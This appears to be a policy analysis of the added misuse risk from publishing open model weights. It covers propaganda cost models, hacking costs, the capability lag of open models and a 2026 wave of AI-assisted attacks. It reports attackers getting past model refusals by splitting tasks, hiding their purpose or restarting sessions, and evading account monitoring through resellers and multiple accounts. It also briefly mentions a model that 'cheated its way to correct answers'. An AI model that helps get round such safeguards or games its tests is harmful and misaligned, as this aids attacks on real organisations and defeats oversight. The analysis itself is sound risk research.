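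A stricter provider widens that range. If an identity check raised the price of an account to $200, and better monitoring caught it after 100 messages, scrutiny would add $2 to the cost of each message and stop even the tailored fraud. If monitoring were so weak that an account lasted for a million messages, scrutiny would add a thousandth of a cent per message and stop hardly anyone. Stolen API keys make closed access even cheaper.

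Limits on volume work in much the same way. If each account can send 10,000 messages a day, someone who wants to send a million a day needs 100 accounts at once. At $10 each, these cost $1,000, which is small compared with the $5,000 a day they would spend replacing banned accounts. The formula assumes that every account lasts equally long, but B probably falls as a campaign grows, because a provider may find it easier to link hundreds of accounts sending similar messages than to notice one.

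### Musser's model of influence operations

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives the clearest early estimate of what scrutiny is worth against propaganda. Musser, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the cost of writing social media posts by hand, with a closed model, and with an open one.

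Musser took his figures for wages and writing speeds mostly from press reports and job advertisements about Russian propaganda outfits. Their writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost 44 cents on average. A model could write one for 0.06 to 2.4 cents, but he assumed that in most campaigns a person would still check each draft.

Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and α how many times faster that person can review a draft than write a post. Let c be the computing cost of a draft and p the share of drafts that are usable. The model saves money when

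(w / (αL) + c) / p < w / L

The left side is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, divided by p because the propagandist also pays for unusable drafts. Computing costs so little that the condition comes close to α > 1/p. If someone can review four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, at least one draft in four must be usable.

Nobody knew how fast propagandists could review drafts, so Musser took a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers. He drew 10,000 random combinations of his uncertain values. On average, using the model saved money once at least 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51% for that threshold. If 75% were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them by hand, though the saving could range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

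He then added monitoring, supposing that each ban would cost the propagandist between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. He multiplied this cost by the chance that any one draft leads to a ban, which is the same calculation as A/B. Monitoring made little difference when that chance was below 0.1%. The provider would have to catch the propagandist about once in every 25 drafts to cancel the entire $3 million saving from a closed model with 75% usable drafts and make him go back to human writers.

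An open alternative takes away most of this power, because the propagandist can switch to it instead of going back to human writers. If the open model produces 90% as many usable drafts as the closed one, Musser found, even ideal monitoring of the closed model adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. (He also gives a figure of $740,000 for a slightly worse open model, with 70% usable drafts against 75%, but his own formula gives something nearer $100,000.)

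Musser compared two different models, but his formula also covers publishing the weights of the closed model itself. The open copy would then be as good as the closed one, so monitoring could cost this propagandist no more than the expense of setting up the copy. Publication could be worth up to $3 million to him if no other open model were good enough, but it would be worth less than $250,000 if a model 90% as good were already available to download.

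Small campaigns gain less. Musser assumed that adapting an open model would cost $600 and found that doing so became worthwhile at about 130,000 posts if the closed provider caught one draft in 1,000. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts. Few propagandists write that many, so most depend on someone else to publish a model.

These are estimates of cost, and a cheaper campaign doesn't necessarily change more minds. Musser also left out the fake accounts needed to spread the posts. These accounts often cost more than writing the posts, and they cost the same whether the model is open or closed. Propagandists also don't always choose the cheapest tool. When Musser wrote, some networks on Twitter had already posted ChatGPT's standard refusals by mistake, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored model and not checking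 the results.

### What has changed since 2023

Computing has become much cheaper. Musser used a price of $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, while GPT-5 nano cost $0.40 per million output tokens in January 2026. The drop hardly affects his estimate of the savings, because nearly all the cost came from paying people.

Hardware is also less of an obstacle. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, estimated the computing needed to repeat past campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice fraud and deepfakes using open models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Puri measured the computing needed for each piece of text, image or audio and added up the pieces in each campaign. Ten Nvidia V100s, an old type of processor, would be more than enough for any of these campaigns and would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

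Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that such small models can run these campaigns well, though he cites a study in which a model with 7 billion weights was as politically persuasive as many larger ones. His results also suggest that some harms need less volume than people assume. He modelled one campaign on the automated accounts active around the Brexit referendum and estimated its size at 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At half a cent per post, scrutiny would add at most $500 to the campaign's cost, which wouldn't deter a government.

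The human reviewer may matter more than either change. Musser expected most campaigns to need one, but the Chinese app studio that used Claude to play thousands of people on dating apps worked at a scale that left little room to check every message. Without reviewers, ten million posts would cost over $4 million less than writing them by hand. Using a slightly worse open model would also cost the propagandist almost nothing extra, because he could generate more drafts for a fraction of a cent each. Even light monitoring of a closed model might then push him to an open one. But nobody would catch the bad posts, which could give his accounts away.

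### Bulk hacking and the price of open models

An AI agent that looks for software flaws reads far more text than a program that writes spam, so each target costs more, but paid access is still cheap. *Mako* (2026) describes an automated system that used Google's closed Gemini models on 104 test websites for $479 in total, or less than $5 per website. An attacker who expects to steal thousands of dollars from one company would hardly notice this cost. Someone who wants to check 100,000 websites would pay about $460,000 at the same rate, so cheaper computing could make a real difference.

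Small specialised models can cut that cost sharply. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights running on an RTX 5090 completed a Linux security task for about $0.002 per success, compared with $0.18 for Claude Opus 4.7. The $0.002 figure leaves out some running costs, and most of the difference probably comes from using a much smaller model trained for that one task.

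UK AISI published prices in July 2026 for much longer attacks, in which models tried to break through a simulated company network using up to 100 million tokens:

| Model | One long attack simulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (closed) | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 |

V4-Pro got less far in the simulation than the other models. But on shorter tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

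These figures are the prices that the models' developers advertise for their own hosted services, where the developer can see the requests, so they don't show what self-hosting would cost. UK AISI ran the open models with other providers, so its costs may have differed. The prices also partly reflect the design of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. With very long texts, it needs 27% as much computing per token as its predecessor and a tenth as much memory for earlier text, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. A closed developer could use the same design and charge just as little. Openness may still lower prices somewhat, because any hosting provider can offer an open model and compete for customers.

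DeepSeek also charged much less for text that a model had already processed, which makes up most of what an agent reads. Repeated text cost less than half a cent per million tokens when new text cost 43.5 cents. DeepSeek has since raised the price for repeated text to between 2.2 and 4.4 cents, according to its *Models & Pricing*, so a run like UK AISI's would now cost at least about $2. The increase would not affect someone running V4-Pro's weights privately.

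Self-hosting the model for a single attack may well cost more than paying a provider to run it. A run on GLM-5.2 costs $46, which would rent eight H200s for 65 to 96 minutes. At the speed the model's testers recorded, the server would process only about 25 to 40 million of the run's 100 million tokens in that time, though reusing text it had already processed would speed it up. Someone attacking one company would therefore be paying extra for privacy, but someone attacking hundreds could lower the cost of each attack by running many on the server at once.

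In June 2026, few criminals seemed able to work on that scale. Jason Baker, a security consultant, told Axios that attackers did not yet have the skill to expand their operations with AI as much as they wanted.

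## Separating the effect of openness from the capability lag of open models

The best open models are still weaker than the best closed ones, which makes the effect of publishing weights hard to measure. A comparison of the harm people do with each combines two effects, because the open model is less capable, which lowers the harm, and has fewer safeguards, which raises it. In 2026, open models mostly took between two and seven months to match closed ones, depending on the test. Nobody has yet measured the effect of openness with this capability lag fully removed.

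Suppose there is a strong model and a weaker one, and the developer of each could either keep it closed or publish it. Here are some invented numbers of successful attacks per year:

| | Closed access | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 30 | 90 |
| Weaker model | 10 | 30 |

In both rows, publishing the weights triples the number of attacks. But if companies keep the strong model closed and publish only the weaker one, people will see 30 attacks with the closed model and 30 with the open one, and may conclude that openness makes no difference. To find the added risk of publishing the weaker model, they would have to correct for its lower ability:

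added risk = (open weaker model − closed strong model) + (closed strong model − closed weaker model)

The first bracket is the raw comparison, which is 0 here. The second is the effect of the lag, which is 20, so publishing the weaker model adds 20 attacks a year. Publishing the stronger model would add 60 a year, but nobody could learn that from the two observable numbers.

In a government test, the open model Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models managed it on about half of the tasks. This is good evidence that K3 was less capable, but hardly any evidence about the effect of openness, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confuses the two when it uses the result to suggest that alarm about open models may be exaggerated.

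### How far behind open models are

In July 2026 UK AISI used two kinds of test to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 require only a technical background, while the hardest eight usually require at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older.

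The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new. UK AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. The institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in open models from January to September 2025.

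UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. UK AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not adjust its setup to get the most out of them.

Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that, on average, K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a wider gap on the exploit-building test ExploitBench, where K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%.

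CAISI also combines results from several tests into one capability score. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so in general:

change in odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

A model that solves 20% of tasks has odds of 1 to 4, and another 400 points would raise its odds to 10 to 4, or about 71% of tasks. The method can compare models that were given different tests, but K3's cyber score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. By these scores, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking and to the older GPT-5.2 overall.

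The measured lag depends heavily on the test. On a well-known set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On an unpublished software test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Old public tests can make a lag look small because strong models all score near the top and because the questions may be in the training data.

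Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models' average lag on Epoch AI's own index of general ability had grown slightly from the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a similar Epoch index for hacking and ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models. Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

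Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person needs to do them. (Mozilla campaigns for open models.) It found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a small error in either rate would change that date a lot.

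*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent and shortest estimate of the lag. It measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. If a new open model came out every three months and started two months behind, the lag would range from two to five months and average three and a half.

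| | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | long network attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | general | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Barry | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | general | average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | trend across models | 4.4 months |
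| Raschka | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer. The lag may be shorter for attackers with a lot of money, because they could fine-tune an open model themselves. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 purely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and more than doubled its score on ExploitBench. A state might be able to train a model on that scale, though few criminals could.

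An open model can be close to the frontier in general ability but further behind in dangerous skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the open model closest to the frontier in general ability, but Moonshot deliberately reduced its hacking ability. The company told reporters that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista. So part of the lag in hacking is now a choice that a developer could reverse.

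### One model with safeguards on and off

Testing the same model with and without its safeguards removes the lag from the comparison, because the model's underlying ability stays the same. CAISI came close to doing this. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with the safeguards around them switched off. CAISI also ran American models on ten of the tasks with these safeguards switched on, but it counted how many messages went through before a refusal or a block. It did not report how good the resulting exploits were, so the two results can't be compared. Scoring both runs the same way would have given a direct estimate of what the safeguards prevent.

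UK AISI's jailbreak tests come closer to isolating the effect of openness. They suggest that safeguards have a small effect on experts with hours to spend, but they don't show how large the effect is for everyone else.

This design probably understates the added risk, because it covers only some of what published weights allow. Government testers don't lose their accounts after repeated suspicious requests and have no reason to fear that someone will read the logs, so the design doesn't measure the effect of bans and monitoring. It also can't measure what happens when copies stay in use for years. In other ways, the design could overstate the risk. A model keeps its full abilities when its developer switches off the safeguards, while a downloaded copy may have lost some when someone removed its refusals, and its user has to find hardware to run it.

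The test's result also depends on how strong the model's safeguards are. Simple attacks already worked on GLM-5.3 most of the time before Anthropic removed its refusals, so removing refusals from a model with stronger safeguards could make a much larger difference.

### Open and closed models of equal ability

Another way to deal with the lag is to compare the best open model with a closed model from a few months earlier. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 make a reasonable pair, since UK AISI and CAISI both found them about equally good at short hacking tasks. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview make another, since Anthropic found them close in exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by contrast, compared it with models that nobody had matched to it in this way.

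These pairs show a large difference in safeguards, but part of the difference comes from how carefully each company trained its model. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of openness when the open developer was careless.

An open and a closed model may also match on one test but not on another. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks but only with the older Opus 4.5 on the long network attack. Even models of equal ability can differ in price. On tasks that both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost UK AISI $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. If people use the cheaper model more, the extra use will appear in the comparison as an effect of openness, although a closed developer could also cut its price.

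The matched models also come out at different times. Defenders had four months to find and fix flaws with Opus 4.6 before GLM-5.2 appeared. Attackers using GLM-5.2 therefore faced better-defended targets than attackers using Opus 4.6 did in February, so comparing the number of successful attacks with each model would understate the risk that openness adds.

### Before and after the weights appear

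Sometimes a developer offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights, so the same model is first closed and then open. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed a public API and subscriptions from $18 a month. These accounts may describe different stages of the release, since Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai started with vetted partners and then opened an API before releasing the weights.

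A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said the delay was, to their knowledge, the first that a Chinese developer had publicly justified on safety grounds (quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

Moonshot has left similar gaps without giving that reason. It planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of the model's release in July. In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the new model was already available through the company's app and API and that the weights would follow by 4 November. These gaps may be more useful to researchers than Z.ai's because ordinary customers had access from the first day, which allows a comparison between open weights and a public API. GLM-5.3's first days only allow a comparison between open weights and a service for vetted partners, and that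 difference is likely to be much larger.

So far, this design has produced little more than Lambert's observation that not much had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Two weeks is a very short time to measure rare crimes. Attackers who know the weights are coming may also wait for them, which would make closed access look safer than it would have been if it had continued.

A bigger problem is that publication also changes how much misuse investigators can trace to the model. Suppose attackers use a closed model 100 times, and the provider's logs help investigators link 40 of those attacks to it. After publication there are 200 attacks, but without logs investigators can link only 20 to the model. Recorded attacks would fall by half even though actual attacks had doubled. Researchers could avoid this by counting all attacks of a certain kind, whether or not anyone knows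 which model was used, but they would then have to separate the model's effect from that of every other model and tool released around the same time.

### Filling the gaps with a model of the risk

When researchers can't observe the harm, they can estimate it from assumptions. Clymer and colleagues did this for novices facing a closed model's safeguards, Musser for propaganda, and Anterola and colleagues for cybercrime.

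Only risk modeling can account for privacy, volume and permanence together with the loss of refusals, and describe a release that hasn't happened. But its results are only as good as its assumptions, such as the doubled exposure that Anterola and colleagues assigned to open weights. A risk model is more useful when someone varies the inputs and reports which ones change the result, as Commey did with the number of opportunists. Experiments could then focus on measuring those inputs.

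### Why the lag keeps the dispute going

Open models have mostly been less capable than the best closed models, so the record of harm after past releases mostly covers weaker models. Most of those releases did little visible damage. Supporters of openness find this reassuring, while critics attribute it to the time defenders had to prepare, since closed models had reached the same capabilities earlier.

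The value of that head start depends on its length. Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find software flaws, and repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. If an equally capable open model arrives after seven months, 9% of the flaws are left. If it arrives after four months, 25% are left, nearly three times as many. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why shortening the lag by a few months could matter a lot.

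How much of this time defenders can use is also in dispute. Papadatos, of SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If he is right, hospitals may still be exposed when the open model comes out, even though a fix has existed for months.

Defenders would not have that time if an open model matched the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 came closest in hacking. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws in source code, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But it was far behind on ExploitBench, with 54.4% against 78.0%, and the security company Irregular found that it could complete only 3 of 13 long attack scenarios (*AsiaOne's Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). No open model has yet matched the best closed one at every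 stage of an attack, so nobody has observed the effects of releasing one.

People therefore have to extrapolate from weaker models, and the answer depends on how they do it. In the table of invented attacks, publishing the weaker model added 20 attacks a year. If openness multiplies harm by three whatever the model's ability, publishing the strong model adds 60. If openness adds a fixed number of attacks, it adds only 20. Past releases fit both assumptions equally well. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expected a large effect when he warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". (OpenAI sells closed models with such skills.)

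If other developers adopt Moonshot's policy, researchers may not get to observe the release of an open model that extends the frontier in hacking. Such a release could still happen in another field, such as biology, if a developer doesn't check whether a model extends the frontier there before publishing it.

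## Cyberattacks before and after capable open models

In autumn 2026 the British and American governments reported a rise in cyberattacks carried out with AI. The rise began within weeks of Z.ai publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking so far. The attackers used both open and closed models, sometimes in the same attack, and mostly exploited old weaknesses that less capable models could also find. The attacks show that open models are useful to criminals and spies, but it is unclear how many would have failed if the weights had stayed private, partly because investigators rarely know where an attacker's model was running.

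### From a software flaw to stolen data

An attacker needs a way into a computer system, such as a stolen password or a flaw in its software. If he relies on a flaw, he needs an exploit for it and a way to deliver it to the victim. Once inside, he looks for more passwords, moves to other machines and copies whatever is valuable. He then has to sell the data or extort money for it, and he fails if someone notices him too early.

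Models have greatly changed how exploits are built. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* looked at flaws that software makers had already fixed. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it during the patch gap, the time before users install the fix. Working alone, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also produced eight complete exploits from a set of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Anthropic says a shortage of experts used to hold back exploit-building more than any other step in an attack, but that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time.

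Epoch AI's study of open-weight models and the patch gap used GLM-5.3 to build the file-stealing Firefox page that Lambert discussed. This showed that a downloadable model can do this kind of work for skilled people, but one success doesn't show how often the method would work or whether a beginner could use it. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, AsiaOne reports.

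GLM-5.3 is weaker at carrying out a whole attack. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, which required choosing a route, completing steps that depended on one another and recovering from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, moving between machines, writing and repairing its own tools, and extracting the target data. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, though the scenarios in the two tests were not identical.

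Irregular tested the downloadable version of GLM-5.3 without modifying it to remove refusals, and the model refused none of the tasks. Removing refusals would not have helped an attacker in this test.

In about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code memorized during training. The tests may therefore overstate how well the model would find flaws in private software it has never seen.

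### Attacks that used closed models

The best-documented attacks used closed models, because the provider could see what the attackers were doing. Besides the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic has described a Russian-speaking group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it no longer was. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

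Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used Claude for extortion. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic can identify the model used in these cases about as reliably as anyone could, although the attackers may also have used other models that Anthropic couldn't see. These spies and criminals ran large campaigns without open weights and without Fable or Mythos.

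Anthropic also noticed that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread. Anyone can now download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that give a model hacking tools and pass it one task after another. These frameworks replace much of what the hackers in that campaign had to build themselves.

### Early attacks with open models

In June 2025 Google's security researchers found malware that used an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to generate commands during Russian operations against Ukraine. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, describes it as the first malware anyone had seen use a language model in a real attack. The model has been firmly identified, but the malware reached it through Hugging Face's API, so a hosting provider could see and block the requests.

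Google has also seen a China-linked group break into cloud systems and run open models inside them. This is the clearest known case of a use that only published weights allow, because the victim's own machines ran the model and no AI company received the requests.

The evidence about Taiwan is much weaker. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that "open-source AI agents" had carried out an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios, which did not name a model. An agent consists of a model and the software that directs it, and open-source software can direct a closed model. The finding came out the same week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, about two weeks before the weights were due, so the attackers cannot have used a published copy of that model.

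### The surge of autumn 2026

Most of the attacks that made news that autumn involved ARTEX, a free framework released in July 2026 for testing an organisation's defences. ARTEX can carry out an attack with little human help, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data, using whichever model its user chooses. According to Hale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, the FBI said its misuse had begun by August.

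ARTEX disappeared from the software site GitHub on 8 October, but this did little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after that date. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. The attackers had found services that returned customers' records without properly checking who was requesting them. The security company CrowdStrike linked the campaign to ARTEX after finding the attackers' servers (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). Vehent writes that the attackers mainly used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, an open model, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used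 AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect, who may be a 26-year-old in southern China, also used Anthropic's Claude Code.

Vehent concludes from such attacks that account bans no longer work, calling them "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". Account bans can't stop someone who runs a model privately, but he gives no evidence that these attackers did so. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own API. If the attackers used that API, DeepSeek could have seen their requests and closed their accounts, and publishing the weights made no difference to the attack.

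The same doubt applies to the largest campaign. CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that a Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, targeted more than 200 organisations, and broken deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. It recovered transcripts of the AI agents' work because the attackers sometimes left their control server exposed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) found no confirmation from a government or a victim, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

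In other cases, investigators named the framework but not the model. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to reach the customers of a compromised software application, sometimes gaining high-level access in less than three hours. Attackers also reportedly used ARTEX to breach the European Commission in October.

| Attack | Model | How firm is the identification? | Did the attackers run the model themselves? |
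|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage; ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | firm | no |
| Malware used against Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | firm | no |
| Taiwan's government | not named | none | unknown |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, Claude | fairly firm | unknown for the open models |
| 200 organisations (Vapor Panda) | DeepSeek and another commercial model | fairly firm, from one company | unknown |
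| Storm-0940; European Commission | not named | none | unknown |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the low cost to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC gave no count of attacks and no estimate of how many used open models or resold access.

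The agency found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

The attackers did not need much skill to direct these agents. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker simply asked the agent to find a way in, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui also said that attackers easily overcome the safeguards of older models such as DeepSeek's, and that if a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), which reports these remarks, does not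 name the model used in the Argentine attack.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), names ARTEX but no model. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The FBI did not identify the attackers or say how many attacks it knew of. The warning is good evidence that automated attacks are widespread, but it doesn't show whether publishing model weights contributed to them.

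### Why the timing proves little

The attacks increased soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but several other things happened at about the same time. ARTEX, a free framework that made open models easy to use, came out in July, and criminals were misusing it by August. Open models had been good enough for ordinary hacking well before then. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5, an open model released in January 2026, competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks. If open models alone were enough to cause a surge, it should probably have started earlier, so the release of ARTEX fits the timing better.

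Closed models also improved. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test UK AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The most capable models in UK AISI's tests have consistently been closed, so these two probably were too. An attacker with a stolen key or a reseller's account benefits when closed models get better, even if nobody publishes new weights.

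The surge in newly disclosed software flaws is a poor measure of attacks, because defenders were also using AI to look for flaws. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026), the NCSC had already told organisations to expect a wave of fixes for old problems. Z.ai said in August that its models alone had found more than 2,400 flaws. That autumn's computer outages are also a poor measure. Johnson reports that the rush to install fixes seems to have caused some of them, and Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that US officials blamed most on technical faults.

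Defenders' fixes can help attackers for a while. Each fix opens a patch gap, the period before everyone has updated, and a model that builds exploits quickly lets attackers use more of these gaps. Publishing GLM-5.3's weights may have helped attackers most in this way, but there is little sign of it in the known attacks. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, which could include flaws with published fixes. In the South Korean case, though, the attackers used GLM-5.3 only in a supporting role, and the flaws were of a kind that security testers have reported for twenty years.

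The known cases also leave out careful attackers. Anthropic reported the attacks that used Claude, and investigators learned about several of those that used open models because the attackers left their servers exposed. The share of attacks that involve self-hosted models could therefore be much larger than the public cases suggest.

All this fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration without a sudden jump. It also fits a larger effect that investigators can't yet see.

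### How much openness adds to hacking

Refusals don't work well against hacking, so publishing a model's weights removes less protection there than it would if they did. Attackers and defenders send such similar requests that a developer can't refuse one group without hindering the other. GLM-5.3 attempted all of Irregular's attacks without any tampering, and Claude helped several groups that split up their work or hid its purpose.

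Monitoring probably matters more, because a long automated attack gives the provider many chances to notice it. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an attacker's requests and 0.5% of an honest security tester's. After 300 requests from each account, banning accounts with at least three flags would ban 58% of the attackers, but also 19% of the testers. After 3,000 requests, a threshold of 22 flags would ban about 95% of the attackers and only 5% of the testers. The results improve because the provider has ten times as much evidence about each account, even though the classifier is no better at judging a single request.

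An attacker who spreads those 3,000 requests over ten accounts leaves the provider only 300 requests per account to judge by. Resellers, which the NCSC mentions, make this easy. If attackers can cheaply buy hidden access to a closed model, they need published weights less, so publishing the weights adds less risk.

Suppose criminals carry out 150 attacks in a month with open models they run themselves. If those models had stayed closed, the criminals might still have carried out 100 of the attacks by using resellers or stolen keys. Publishing the weights then added 50 attacks, although investigators would find an open model behind all 150. If providers had shut down most of the resellers and only 30 of the attacks could have gone ahead, publication would have added 120. Nobody has measured how often attackers would switch to closed models in this way. The rate probably differs between a teenager,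 who may not know a reseller, and a spy agency, which can create its own accounts.

For the attacks seen in 2026, publishing a model's weights therefore seems to add moderate risk compared with offering the model through an ordinary public API. Most of the added risk comes from attackers being able to work without a provider seeing or banning them, and little comes from the loss of refusals. The added risk is probably larger for long campaigns against many targets, which are hard to hide from a provider, than for a single break-in.

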